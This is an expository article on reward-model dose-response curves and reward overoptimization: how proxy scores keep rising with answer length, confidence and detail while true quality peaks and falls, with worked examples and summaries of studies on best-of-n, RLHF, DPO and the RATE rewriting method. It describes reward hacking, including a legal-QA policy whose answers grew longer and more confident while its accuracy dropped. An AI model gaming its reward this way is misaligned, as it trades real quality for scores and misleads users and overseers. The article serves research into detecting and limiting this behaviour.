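# How reward changes with length, confidence and detail in language models

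## Reward models and dose-response curves

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to grade text. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as an estimate of the answer's quality. Developers use this score to train other language models and to choose among their answers. The score also varies with properties that readers may want only in moderation, such as length, confidence of tone and amount of specific detail. In pharmacology, a dose-response curve relates the amount of a drug to its effect. Here, it gives the expected score at each amount of one of these properties. The curve's shape matters because training on the score pushes a model toward whatever scores highest.

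### How pairs of answers become scores

A reward model is trained on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the preferred answer in each pair labeled. The labels don't have to come from careful readers. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three such datasets. One held about 19,600 human comparisons of long-form answers to questions. Another held 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, labeled by users' upvotes. The third held 40,000 pairs of dialogue turns, all written by a language model and labeled according to the instructions it was given. For example, a turn written under an instruction to be unhelpful was labeled as the worse one.

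The usual reward model is an ordinary language model with a small extra layer. Instead of predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word), it computes one number from its internal state at the end of the answer. To get from pairs to numbers, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for contests between two items. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to one prompt, then

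P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%. A lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%.

Training adjusts the scores to make the labels in the data as probable as possible. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the loss for each pair as the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the actual winner. The loss is 0.69 when the scores tie, 0.13 when the winner leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The labels don't show how much better the winner was, so a reward model learns a two-point gap between two kinds of answer only because one kind wins about 88% of the time.

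### What the size of a score means

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding five points to both scores leaves the predicted probability unchanged, so a score of zero has no special meaning. The added constant can also differ from prompt to prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) calls the model "underdetermined" for this reason. Combining several reward models required comparable scores, so the researchers added a penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

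The unit of the reward score is arbitrary, as is its zero. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides the score difference in the formula by a noise scale β. The larger β is, the less the labels depend on which answer is better. If one answer really is two points better than another, labelers with β = 1 choose it 88% of the time, and labelers with β = 2 choose it only 73% of the time. The standard formula has no β, so for the same two answers, a reward model will learn a gap of two points from the first group's labels and a gap of one point from the second group's.

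Reward scales differ a great deal between models. Before any reinforcement learning, the starting models of Singhal and colleagues had average scores of −0.45, 0.05 and 4.4 on the three collections, each under its own reward model. The 4.4 is not evidence of better answers, and they warn against comparing rewards across the settings. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, recorded scores from many models on the same data. Models trained by direct preference optimization, a method whose scores are sums of log-probabilities, gave large negative numbers. Most ordinary reward models' scores did not have the mean of zero and spread of one that would suit reinforcement learning.

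Researchers therefore adjust reward scores before comparing them across models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shift each reward model's scores so that the starting model's average score is zero. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) rescales each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1 over the dataset, so the results depend on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in that dataset.

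The shape of a curve is still meaningful. Adding a constant to the rewards shifts the curve up or down, and multiplying them by a positive number stretches it vertically, but neither moves a peak to a different length or turns a rise into a fall. So it makes sense to ask whether two reward models peak at the same length, but not which has the higher peak.

The same prompts have to appear at every dose. If the long answers respond to one set of prompts and the short answers to another, the apparent effect of length will include differences between the prompts' constants. The formula leaves these constants free, but in six open reward models they carried some information about quality. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) subtracted from each of these models' scores the average for its prompt, which they estimated from separate reference answers. This left every ranking within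 a prompt intact. But when they pooled answers to all the prompts and kept the top-scoring 30%, the subtraction lowered the average helpfulness of the kept answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4.

### From scores to behavior

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on preference pairs and use it to train a language model that can already follow instructions. The language model, called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the proxy reward, and the quality it stands for is the true reward. Researchers measure true reward by asking people, checking correctness, or using a stronger "gold" reward model in place of people.

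Best-of-n sampling needs no training. The policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Setting n = 1 leaves the policy's output unchanged, but at n = 1,000 the kept answer can be quite unusual for that policy.

Both methods move the output away from where it started, and researchers measure the distance with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For an optimized distribution P and a starting distribution Q it is

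KL(P‖Q) = the average of log P(y) − log Q(y) over answers y drawn from P

The divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. At one nat, the optimized model assigns its own answers, on a geometric average, about 2.7 times the probability that the starting model does. Most RLHF systems subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward to discourage the policy from drifting. Aouad and colleagues treat the divergence as a budget that limits optimization pressure, meaning how hard the procedure pushes toward high proxy reward.

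For best-of-n, researchers often calculate the divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives 0.64 nats for 4 samples, 1.84 for 16 and 5.9 for 1,000, so each doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats. Researchers often treat the formula as exact, but *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) states it as an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact divergence in small examples where the exact value levels off. This happens when a policy has only a few possible answers, because further samples repeat earlier ones and the output stops changing while the formula's value keeps growing.

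### Dose, response and a worked example

In a dose-response curve for a reward model, the dose is the amount of an attribute in an answer, such as its number of tokens, its stated confidence, or its number of specific claims. The response is the reward, although machine-learning papers usually use "response" to mean the model's answer. The curve shows how expected reward changes with the dose when everything else is held fixed as far as the design allows.

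Saturation is a range of doses over which more of the attribute adds almost no reward. Reward has no natural unit, so "almost no" means small relative to how much scores vary in general. A curve can saturate without reversing. A reversal is a change of direction, for example from rising to falling, and it makes the curve nonmonotonic.

An illustration with invented numbers makes the terms concrete. Suppose that the true reward for an answer of x tokens is 1 − ((x − 300)/100)^2, and that the proxy reward rises by 0.01 per token without limit. With the proxy's arbitrary zero placed at an empty answer, the values are:

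| Tokens | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 2 |
| 300 | 1 | 3 |
| 400 | 0 | 4 |
| 500 | −3 | 5 |

True reward rises with length up to 300 tokens, then falls. It saturates briefly at the peak, staying within 0.01 of its maximum between 290 and 310 tokens. One more token adds about 0.02 to true reward at 200 tokens, but subtracts 0.02 at 400 and 0.04 at 500. The proxy neither saturates nor reverses, and each added token raises it by 0.01 at all three lengths.

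### Observed and manipulated curves

Researchers can draw such a curve from data in two ways. The first is to collect answers as models wrote them, sort them by dose and average the scores in each group, as Singhal and colleagues did for length in steps of 20 tokens. This gives an observed curve, which shows the expected reward among answers that have a given dose. The second is to take one answer and change only its dose. This gives a manipulated curve, which shows the expected reward if someone set the dose. Both curves in the worked example are manipulated curves.

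Observed and manipulated curves can differ widely, because long answers differ from short ones in more than length. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) showed this by treating a sentiment classifier as a reward model. Length should hardly affect such a classifier's scores. They drew samples of film reviews in which long reviews were increasingly likely to be positive. Across these samples, the effect of length estimated by comparing long and short reviews changed sharply, while their own estimate, based on rewriting the reviews, stayed near zero.

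Rewriting a text to change one property can also change others, which distorts the measured effect. In another experiment, typos were added only to film reviews that began with a vowel, a property that should not affect the score. One review with typos scored −7.6. GPT-4o then rewrote it to begin with a consonant and, without being asked, fixed the typos. The score rose to −5.6, which made it look as if starting with a vowel had lowered the score by two points. When GPT-4o rewrote the text again to begin with a vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites, both free of typos, gives the correct effect of zero.

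The method compares the score of a rewrite with the score of a rewrite of that rewrite. It works if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions, and if those side effects add to the score independently of the attribute. The published method handles attributes that are either present or absent, so it estimates the difference between two points on the curve produced by manipulating the attribute.

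Length and detail pose a further difficulty because an answer can be lengthened in different ways, such as by adding an example, a caveat or plain repetition. Reber and colleagues accept this kind of ambiguity as unavoidable because the wording of the rewriting instruction helps determine which attribute the experiment changes. A curve produced by manipulating length is therefore specific to the way the answers were lengthened.

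### Where optimization leads

If the proxy reward itself rises and then falls with length, optimization moves the policy toward the proxy's peak and gains nothing by going further. Singhal and colleagues built such a proxy by replacing the learned reward model with a score based only on length, 1 − |length/L − 1|, which peaks at a target length L. With targets of 156, 250 and 120 tokens on their three datasets, training with a KL penalty moved the average length from 100 tokens to 118, from 203 to 252, and from 59 to 98. Without the penalty, the averages were 167, 248 and 163, so the policy did not always stop close to the peak. In the dialogue setting, answers overshot the target by an average of 43 tokens. When a policy stops near the proxy's peak, the damage depends on how far that peak is from the peak of the true reward. If the proxy in the worked example peaked at 350 tokens, a policy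 at that peak would earn a true reward of 0.75.

In the worked example, proxy reward keeps rising with response length. True reward rises too up to 300 tokens, but then it falls. A policy that goes from 300 to 500 tokens gains two points of proxy reward and loses four points of true reward. Optimization exploits this divergence, and optimizing past the point where true reward begins to fall is called overoptimization.

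Sound training data can produce a proxy like this. Suppose labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula with the true reward, and the pairs contain only answers of 200 and 300 tokens. The longer answer wins 73% of the time, and the proxy correctly predicts this because it scores that answer one point higher. When the choice is between 300 and 400 tokens, the proxy again predicts that 73% of labelers will choose the longer answer, but only 27% do. Gao and colleagues use answer length to describe the same kind of failure, and they mention seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been preferable.

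A proxy score could also fall and then rise again at untested doses. For example, it could follow the true curve down to −1.25 at 450 tokens and then climb by 0.01 per token. An experimenter who measured answers of 200, 300 and 400 tokens would find a peak at 300 and expect optimization to stop there. It might, if the optimizer moves in small steps and each step has to raise the score. But the score passes its old maximum at 675 tokens, so best-of-n sampling that drew a 700-token answer would select it over a 300-token one, although its true reward is −15. This shape is logically possible but has not been documented so far. Bradley-Terry training does not rule it out, because the loss directly constrains scores only for answers in the training pairs.

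## How optimization moves a model along the curve

How far a policy overshoots the best length depends on the optimization pressure. Researchers usually study overoptimization by plotting true reward against the KL divergence from the starting model, and the standard curves come from Gao and colleagues.

### True reward and KL divergence

Tracing such a curve takes a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters. They labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model at every stage.

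On average over many prompts, gold reward rose at first and then fell, while proxy reward kept rising. The pattern was less regular on single prompts. One prompt was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 samples, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, 0.23, and its gold score was 0.48. Among 100 samples, a sentence about a tornado had the highest proxy score, 0.90, but its gold score was −0.34. Among 30,000 samples, a description of a pothole had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.55.

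Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to the average curve for each method. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, and let a and b be constants that depend on the method and the reward model. The gain in gold reward over the starting model is

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The best-of-n curve is a parabola. Its slope is a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gain is a²/(4b). (An appendix to the paper calls a/(2b) the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, at twice the distance and four times the KL divergence of the peak.

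For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d. The gain peaks where the slope is zero, at d = e^(a/b − 1), and its value there is b times d. It returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), about 2.7 times the distance and 7.4 times the divergence of the peak, so this curve falls more gently. The slope is infinite at d = 0, and Gao and colleagues don't expect the formula to hold near the starting model.

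Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats). It also predicted the gold scores well when they later sampled up to 60,000 answers (about 10 nats). Larger proxy reward models had a smaller b, so gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. Using a larger policy hardly moved the peak, which came at almost the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

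The horizontal axis of these curves shows optimization pressure, measured as KL divergence, so a fall in gold reward at 8 nats could come from a change in length, confidence or any other attribute of the answers. KL divergence is also an inconsistent measure of pressure. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, and a policy can drift in ways that affect neither the gold nor the proxy reward. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao and colleagues said they used KL divergence mostly because earlier work did. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked more alike.

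### Why noise is not enough to explain the fall

One might put the fall down to luck. If a proxy score is the true reward plus a random error, then a search for high scores will turn up many answers with large positive errors. Gao and colleagues worked out what would follow. Let X be the true reward and Z an independent error, both with normal distributions. Among answers with a proxy score of c, the average true reward is

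E[X | X + Z = c] = E[X] + (c − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the errors vary as much as the true rewards do, the fraction at the end is one half. An answer that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 1.5 points better than average, and the other 1.5 points are error. More noise makes the fraction smaller, but it stays above zero. So a higher proxy score always means a higher expected true reward, although the true reward rises by less than the score. This also holds approximately if the errors are bounded and very small.

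Gold reward fell in the experiments, so the errors must have had a different distribution or been related to the answers. If the errors are heavy-tailed, as in a Cauchy distribution, the highest proxy scores are due almost entirely to error, and expected true reward falls back toward its starting level. But Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that optimization takes the policy outside the reward model's training data, where the proxy is less reliable.

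Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence for this explanation in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*. They checked whether answers that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning contained tokens that the reward model's training data did not support in that context, and paired each answer with the initial model's answer to the same prompt. The proxy agreed with a gold model on 75.91% of pairs when the policy's answer had only supported tokens and on 58.10% when it had unsupported ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Answers with unsupported tokens also became more common as training went on.

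Length can also mislead a reward model within its training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of informative answers that tend to be long, so that length predicts quality in the training pairs even if adding words to an answer doesn't improve it. The reward model has learned an observed curve, but the policy changes length directly and so moves along the manipulated curve. Gao and colleagues expect this mistake to act much like noise, wasting optimization without lowering true reward, which would fall only if the extra words made answers worse.

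### From a length curve to an overoptimization curve

The example below uses invented numbers to illustrate how a curve over length produces a curve over KL divergence. In this example, true reward peaks at 300 tokens and proxy reward rises by 0.01 per token. The derivation is not a finding of Gao and colleagues.

Suppose that the lengths of the starting model's answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 200 tokens and a standard deviation of 50. The optimizer maximizes average proxy reward minus t times the KL divergence, so a smaller t means more pressure. This problem has a known solution, called an exponential tilt. It multiplies the starting probability of each answer by exp(proxy/t) and rescales the results to sum to one. When the proxy is linear in length, the tilt shifts the mean of the normal distribution and leaves its spread unchanged. The shift is

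0.01 × 50² / t = 25/t tokens

Two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 50 tokens and means s tokens apart have a KL divergence of s²/(2 × 50²), or s²/5000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a distance of d corresponds to a shift in the mean of about 70.7d tokens.

At a mean length of m, the average true reward is 0.75 − ((m − 300)/100)². Even at the best mean length it is 0.75 instead of 1, because individual answers still vary in length. The starting value is −0.25. Substituting m = 200 + 70.7d and subtracting the starting value gives

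gain in true reward = d(1.414 − 0.5d)

This has the form of the best-of-n law, with a = 1.414 and b = 0.5.

| KL weight t | Mean length (tokens) | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in proxy reward | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 250 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.25 | 300 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.167 | 350 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.125 | 400 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 450 | 12.5 | 2.5 | −1.25 |

The gain peaks at 2 nats and returns to zero at 8. Halving the KL weight from 0.25 to 0.125 eliminates the entire gain.

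The exact formula assumes that the true curve is a parabola, the proxy is a straight line, lengths start out normally distributed, and the optimizer finds the exact optimum. It also assumes that optimization changes how often each length occurs but not the distribution of answers at that length. Real methods break some of these assumptions. Best-of-n sampling would keep the longest of n answers, which also narrows the spread of lengths. With n = 25, the mean length would be about 298 tokens, at a KL divergence of about 2.3 nats. Reinforcement learning would probably also change wording unrelated to length, and so use more KL divergence to reach the same mean.

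The KL divergence at which true reward peaks depends on the starting model as well as the length curve. In this setup, it is D²/(2σ²) nats, where D is the distance from the starting mean length to the best mean length and σ is the standard deviation of the starting lengths. If the standard deviation were 25 tokens, the peak would still be at 300 tokens, but reaching it would take 8 nats. If the starting mean were already 300 tokens, any pressure would lower true reward. A KL budget that is safe for one model can therefore be too large for another, even when readers want the same length from both.

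The hump alone also isn't enough to identify the attribute that produced it, because any attribute with similar true and proxy curves would give the same hump.

### Curves without a single peak

Optimizing an imperfect proxy to a high KL budget doesn't always harm true quality. The harm depends on whether optimization favors the answers that the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example of a harmless imperfect proxy, one equal to the true reward plus a constant. This proxy's scores are wrong, but it ranks every answer correctly, so taking more samples can't lower expected true reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, therefore goes too far when it describes the harm as inevitable.

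A proxy that rises with length and then declines can also limit the loss of true reward. Suppose the proxy in the worked example were a parabola of the same width as the true curve, but with its peak at 350 tokens. The gain in true reward would reach about 1.17 at a mean length of 308 tokens, then fall back and level off at 1. Under the linear proxy, the gain would fall without limit.

According to *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025), true reward under methods such as best-of-n can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper presents a theorem that true reward can change direction at most once, which would make the best number of samples fairly easy to find.

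The theorem is too broad because it covers any bounded true reward. Suppose an answer has a true reward of 1 if its proxy score lies between the 89th and 91st percentiles or between the 99.89th and 99.91st, and 0 otherwise. Expected true reward under best-of-n is 0.080 at n = 10, 0.018 at n = 100 and 0.074 at n = 1,000, before it falls toward zero. This true reward is contrived, but it shows that a fall after the first peak doesn't rule out a second peak. Expected true reward does change direction only once if true reward itself changes direction only once as the proxy score rises.

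The rise and fall also appears when true reward is correctness. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), best-of-n accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as n increased. Accuracy kept improving in a version that penalized unfamiliar answers.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) recorded how a model's answers changed during reinforcement learning on legal questions. Between training steps 15 and 45, proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the model's answers were on average 86 words longer than before training and contained more citations, and a score for confident, lawyerly style had risen from 0.84 to 0.98. On 320 held-out questions, 141 answers had gone from right to wrong and only 4 from wrong to right. Since length, style and accuracy changed together, the experiment doesn't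 separate the effect of one attribute from another.

The KL divergence logged at step 45 was only about 0.007 nats. This is more likely an average per token than the divergence between whole answers, so it isn't comparable with the divergences in Gao and colleagues' curves. If it were the divergence between whole answers, it could have moved the chance of a correct answer by at most 6 percentage points from its starting value.

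### Training without a separate reward model

Direct alignment methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that these methods still overoptimize. They trained language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of KL constraint. They measured true reward by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to a human one.

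For all three methods, this win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, but the largest model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Under loose constraints, most models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the training data.

The reinforcement learning formula of Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence, which is the form of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well as their formula, so these data don't favor either one. Both describe the rise and fall in win rate well, but a good fit is weak evidence about what causes it.

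Rafailov and colleagues also measured how well length explained the variation in these policies' implicit rewards. The implicit reward of a policy trained with DPO is proportional to the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the starting model's. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more under tight KL budgets than under loose ones. They hypothesize that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on simple features such as length. If so, a tight KL budget limits how far a policy moves but makes length a larger part of the movement. A length penalty changed the curve but didn't remove the decline.

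They trace part of the problem to gaps in the preference data. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. A policy that splits its probability evenly between those two answers minimizes the DPO loss, but so does one that always gives the third answer, which was never compared with either. An ordinary reward model has the same gap in its scores, and a separate optimizer may or may not find it. In direct alignment, the policy itself defines the scores, so any error in the scores is also an error in the policy.

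### Stopping points and the amount of data

If true reward peaks at a certain proxy reward, a developer can try to stop optimizing there. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, call such values "proxy points". They studied systems that add up the scores of several reward models, each for a different aspect of quality. The worked example has only one reward model, and its proxy point is an average proxy reward of 3, which corresponds to a mean length of 300 tokens.

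Moskovitz and colleagues found that where these points fall depends strongly on how the component reward models correlate. A threshold measured for one component alone may therefore be wrong when that component is combined with others. For example, a policy that adds detail to score higher on one reward model usually adds length as well, and the added length can push the policy past the range where another reward model is useful.

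Their method treats each threshold as a constraint and gives each reward model a weight that changes during training, so that no model's score goes beyond the range where it is a good guide. They also developed a version that searches for the thresholds within a single training run, though the search still requires some measure of true reward. Dai and colleagues object that such limits can be too strict, because they restrict the policy even where the reward model is still accurate.

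The quantity of preference data sets another limit. Aouad and colleagues derived an upper bound on the gain in true reward:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true reward among possible answers, K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons in the training data, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When K is small, the bound grows with the square root of the KL divergence, much like the early part of Gao and colleagues' curves. Once K passes log(1 + 2pM), more optimization can't raise the bound, because the labels don't contain enough information about which answers are better. So the KL budget should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

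They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For each proxy, they recorded the peak gold reward over all values of n up to 8,192. With the smallest proxy and noiseless labels, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, so it is clearer that the peak grows slowly with M than which formula it follows. From 600 comparisons to 300,000, a 500-fold increase, √(log M) grows by only 40%.

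The theory assigns every answer an independent reward, but a real reward model generalizes between answers that share attributes such as length, which leads it to overrate very long ones. The bound therefore gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't explain why true reward falls.

### Repeating the cycle

Developers can also collect new preferences on the optimized policy's answers, train a new reward model, and optimize again. The new reward model then has examples from the part of the curve that the policy has reached. In the worked example, the new data would include pairs of 300- and 400-token answers in which the longer answer usually loses.

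Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning formula to predict the benefit. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, and the constants stay the same in every round, the gain is

R(d) = d(a − b·log d + b·log k)

With k rounds, the peak would be k times as far from the starting model and k times as high, so four rounds would quadruple the largest possible gain. This may hold only up to some number of rounds, and the assumptions behind it need testing.

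In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, gold reward collapsed and turned negative beyond a divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high divergences, and the gap between proxy and gold reward had narrowed. But most methods improved little after the third round, and every method still showed some overoptimization.

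The best results came from training each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far and restarting the policy from the original model each time. Continuing from the previous round's policy, which is closer to what the formula describes, worked badly. Policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair, and their average gold reward didn't rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. New data can correct the reward model's curve without necessarily repairing a policy that has gone far beyond the peak.

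### Predicting the curve in advance

All these studies found the peak by optimizing past it. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, estimate the early part of the curve before any optimization, using items that several people have rated. For an exponential tilt, they show that the gain in human-rated quality is approximately

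A × √KL + B × KL

A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the human ratings. B measures how the curve bends and includes a correction for skewed proxy scores. It tends to be negative when items with very high or very low proxy scores are worse than average. In the worked example, A is 1.414 and B is −0.5. These values reproduce the curve exactly because a linear proxy and a parabola leave no further terms.

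Real curves are more complicated, and Choi and colleagues make forecasts only up to 0.10 nats. They estimated A and B from 30% of the items in each dataset and predicted the gains on the rest. Using both A and B instead of A alone reduced the average error by 34% for summaries with a human rater as the proxy, 22% for summaries with GPT-4o as the proxy, and 26% for translations. The reduction for stories was 6%, too small to distinguish from zero.

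The range is narrow in practice. Choosing the better of two samples already uses about 0.19 nats of divergence. A model trained with DPO gained about half as much quality, measured by a second reward model, as an ideal tilt would have achieved at the same divergence. A negative B means that gains are slowing and doesn't predict an eventual fall.

In the worked example, 0.10 nats moves the mean length from 200 tokens to about 222, well short of the peak at 300. Nearly all the starting answers are shorter than 350 tokens, so their ratings can't show whether true reward keeps falling at 450 tokens or levels off.

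## What comparisons between two levels can miss

Researchers often test what a reward model favors by comparing answers that have an attribute with answers that lack it, which gives a single number, the difference in average score. RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators), the rewriting method of Reber and colleagues, is a careful version of this comparison that removes several sources of error. However, it still measures reward at only two levels of the attribute, not across its whole range.

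### The average effect of an attribute

RATE gives each answer a label W, which is 1 if the answer has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't. For length, 1 means long and 0 means short. In principle every answer has two versions, Y(1) and Y(0), which differ in the attribute and in nothing else, but the data contain only one of them. The average treatment effect, a standard quantity in causal statistics, is

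ATE = E[R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0))]

Here X is the prompt, R is the reward model's score and E is the average over prompts and answers.

The naive estimate is the average score of the long answers minus that of the short ones. It compares two points on the observed curve and includes the effects of every other difference between the groups. More data of the same kind doesn't fix this, because the error is systematic.

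Reber and colleagues also estimate the effect separately for answers that already have the attribute (the ATT) and for answers that lack it (the ATU). The ATE is the average of the two, weighted by group size. If reward rises and then falls with length, the ATT and ATU can have opposite signs. In the worked example, true reward is 0 at 200 tokens, 1 at 300 and 0 at 400. If a rewriter lengthens 200-token answers to 300 tokens, the ATU is +1. If it shortens 400-token answers to 300 tokens, the longer version has the lower reward, so the ATT is −1. With equal numbers of both, the ATE is zero. A gap between the ATT and ATU can therefore be a sign of a curve, but it can also occur because the long and short answers cover different subjects.

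### Rewriting twice

RATE compares each rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so the side effects of rewriting, such as neat formatting and a slightly formal tone, cancel out. For a short answer, it estimates the effect of length as the score of the lengthened version minus the score of that version shortened again.

Comparing two rewrites, instead of a rewrite and the original, can change the sign of a result. In one published example, the original response explains in about 70 words why people shake their limbs after stretching. ArmoRM, an open reward model, gave it a score of 0.113. The lengthened version, about 120 words, scored 0.127, and that version shortened again, to about 55 words, scored 0.138. Comparing the lengthened version with the original suggests that length raised the score by about 0.013, while comparing the two rewrites suggests that length lowered it by about 0.011.

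The paper also lists the scores of eight randomly drawn answers from the same collection of Reddit explanations. With one rewrite, the longer version scores higher for all eight answers, by 0.019 on average. With two rewrites, it scores higher for only five, and the average difference falls to 0.002. Eight answers are too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how much of an apparent preference can come from the rewriter.

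The proof that this works gives the method's two assumptions a precise form. Let Z be the properties that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and let ξ be the properties that it may change by accident, such as punctuation. The first assumption, that side effects add to the score independently of the attribute, makes the score a sum of two parts:

R = f(X, W, Z) + g(X, ξ)

The second assumption is that the side effects are the same in both directions, meaning that every rewrite draws ξ at random from the same distribution. The average of g is then the same for both rewrites, so subtracting one average score from the other leaves f(X, 1, Z) − f(X, 0, Z), the effect of the attribute.

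These assumptions are less safe for detail than for tone, because a rewriter can't restore facts that an earlier rewrite deleted. Another published sample, a summary of a conversation about treatments for anxiety, scored 0.164. Told to make it less helpful, GPT-4o reduced it to "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. Told to make that more helpful, it wrote a request for more information from the reader, which scored 0.040. The double rewrite therefore gives a slightly negative estimate of helpfulness's effect on this answer's score. The first rewrite had deleted the content in Z, and the rewriter never saw the prompt, which might have helped it recover the subject.

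In the stretching example, the original and the final version both count as short, although one is about 15 words longer. The instruction was only to make the answer "longer" or "shorter", so the change in length varied between answers. The average effect combines these different changes, so we can't use it to work out the reward for a given number of extra words.

### What the experiments found

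In the film-review test, the link between length and sentiment grew stronger over 11 samples. In the last sample, all 4,574 positive reviews were long and all 4,574 negative ones were short. Comparing long reviews with short ones there also meant comparing positive with negative, so no statistical adjustment could separate the effect of length from that of sentiment. RATE can separate them because it rewrites reviews to create the short positive and long negative ones that the sample lacks.

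A second test measured the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's scores, using about 5,150 answers that people had rated for both helpfulness and complexity. The share of complex answers that were helpful rose from half in the first sample to all in the last, where none of the simple answers were helpful. The naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness grew across the samples, while the RATE estimate stayed nearly constant. The true effect is unknown, so the test shows that RATE is stable but not whether its estimate is correct.

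Reber and colleagues then applied the method to reward models in use. For FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, the naive comparison overstated the preference for long answers. The developers of a second model tried to correct several of FsfairX's biases, including length. They removed the remaining length effect, but their model penalized complexity. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalize complexity.

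The paper treats attributes as binary "for simplicity". It suggests splitting continuous ones at a threshold, such as a number of characters, and leaves modeling them explicitly to future work. Binary attributes are a common choice, and *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) also defines the attribute under study as a function that returns 0 or 1. But the theory doesn't require attributes to be binary. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) points to existing methods that estimate dose-response curves for complex treatments.

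### How a reversal goes unnoticed

In the worked example, comparing 200-token answers with longer ones gives a different result for each choice of the higher level. The last column extends a straight line through the two measured points.

| Lengths compared (tokens) | Effect on true reward | Straight-line forecast at 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 200 and 300 | +1 | 3 |
| 200 and 350 | +0.75 | 1.5 |
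| 200 and 400 | 0 | 0 |

True reward at 500 tokens is −3, which none of the comparisons predicts. Each of them is correct about its own two lengths.

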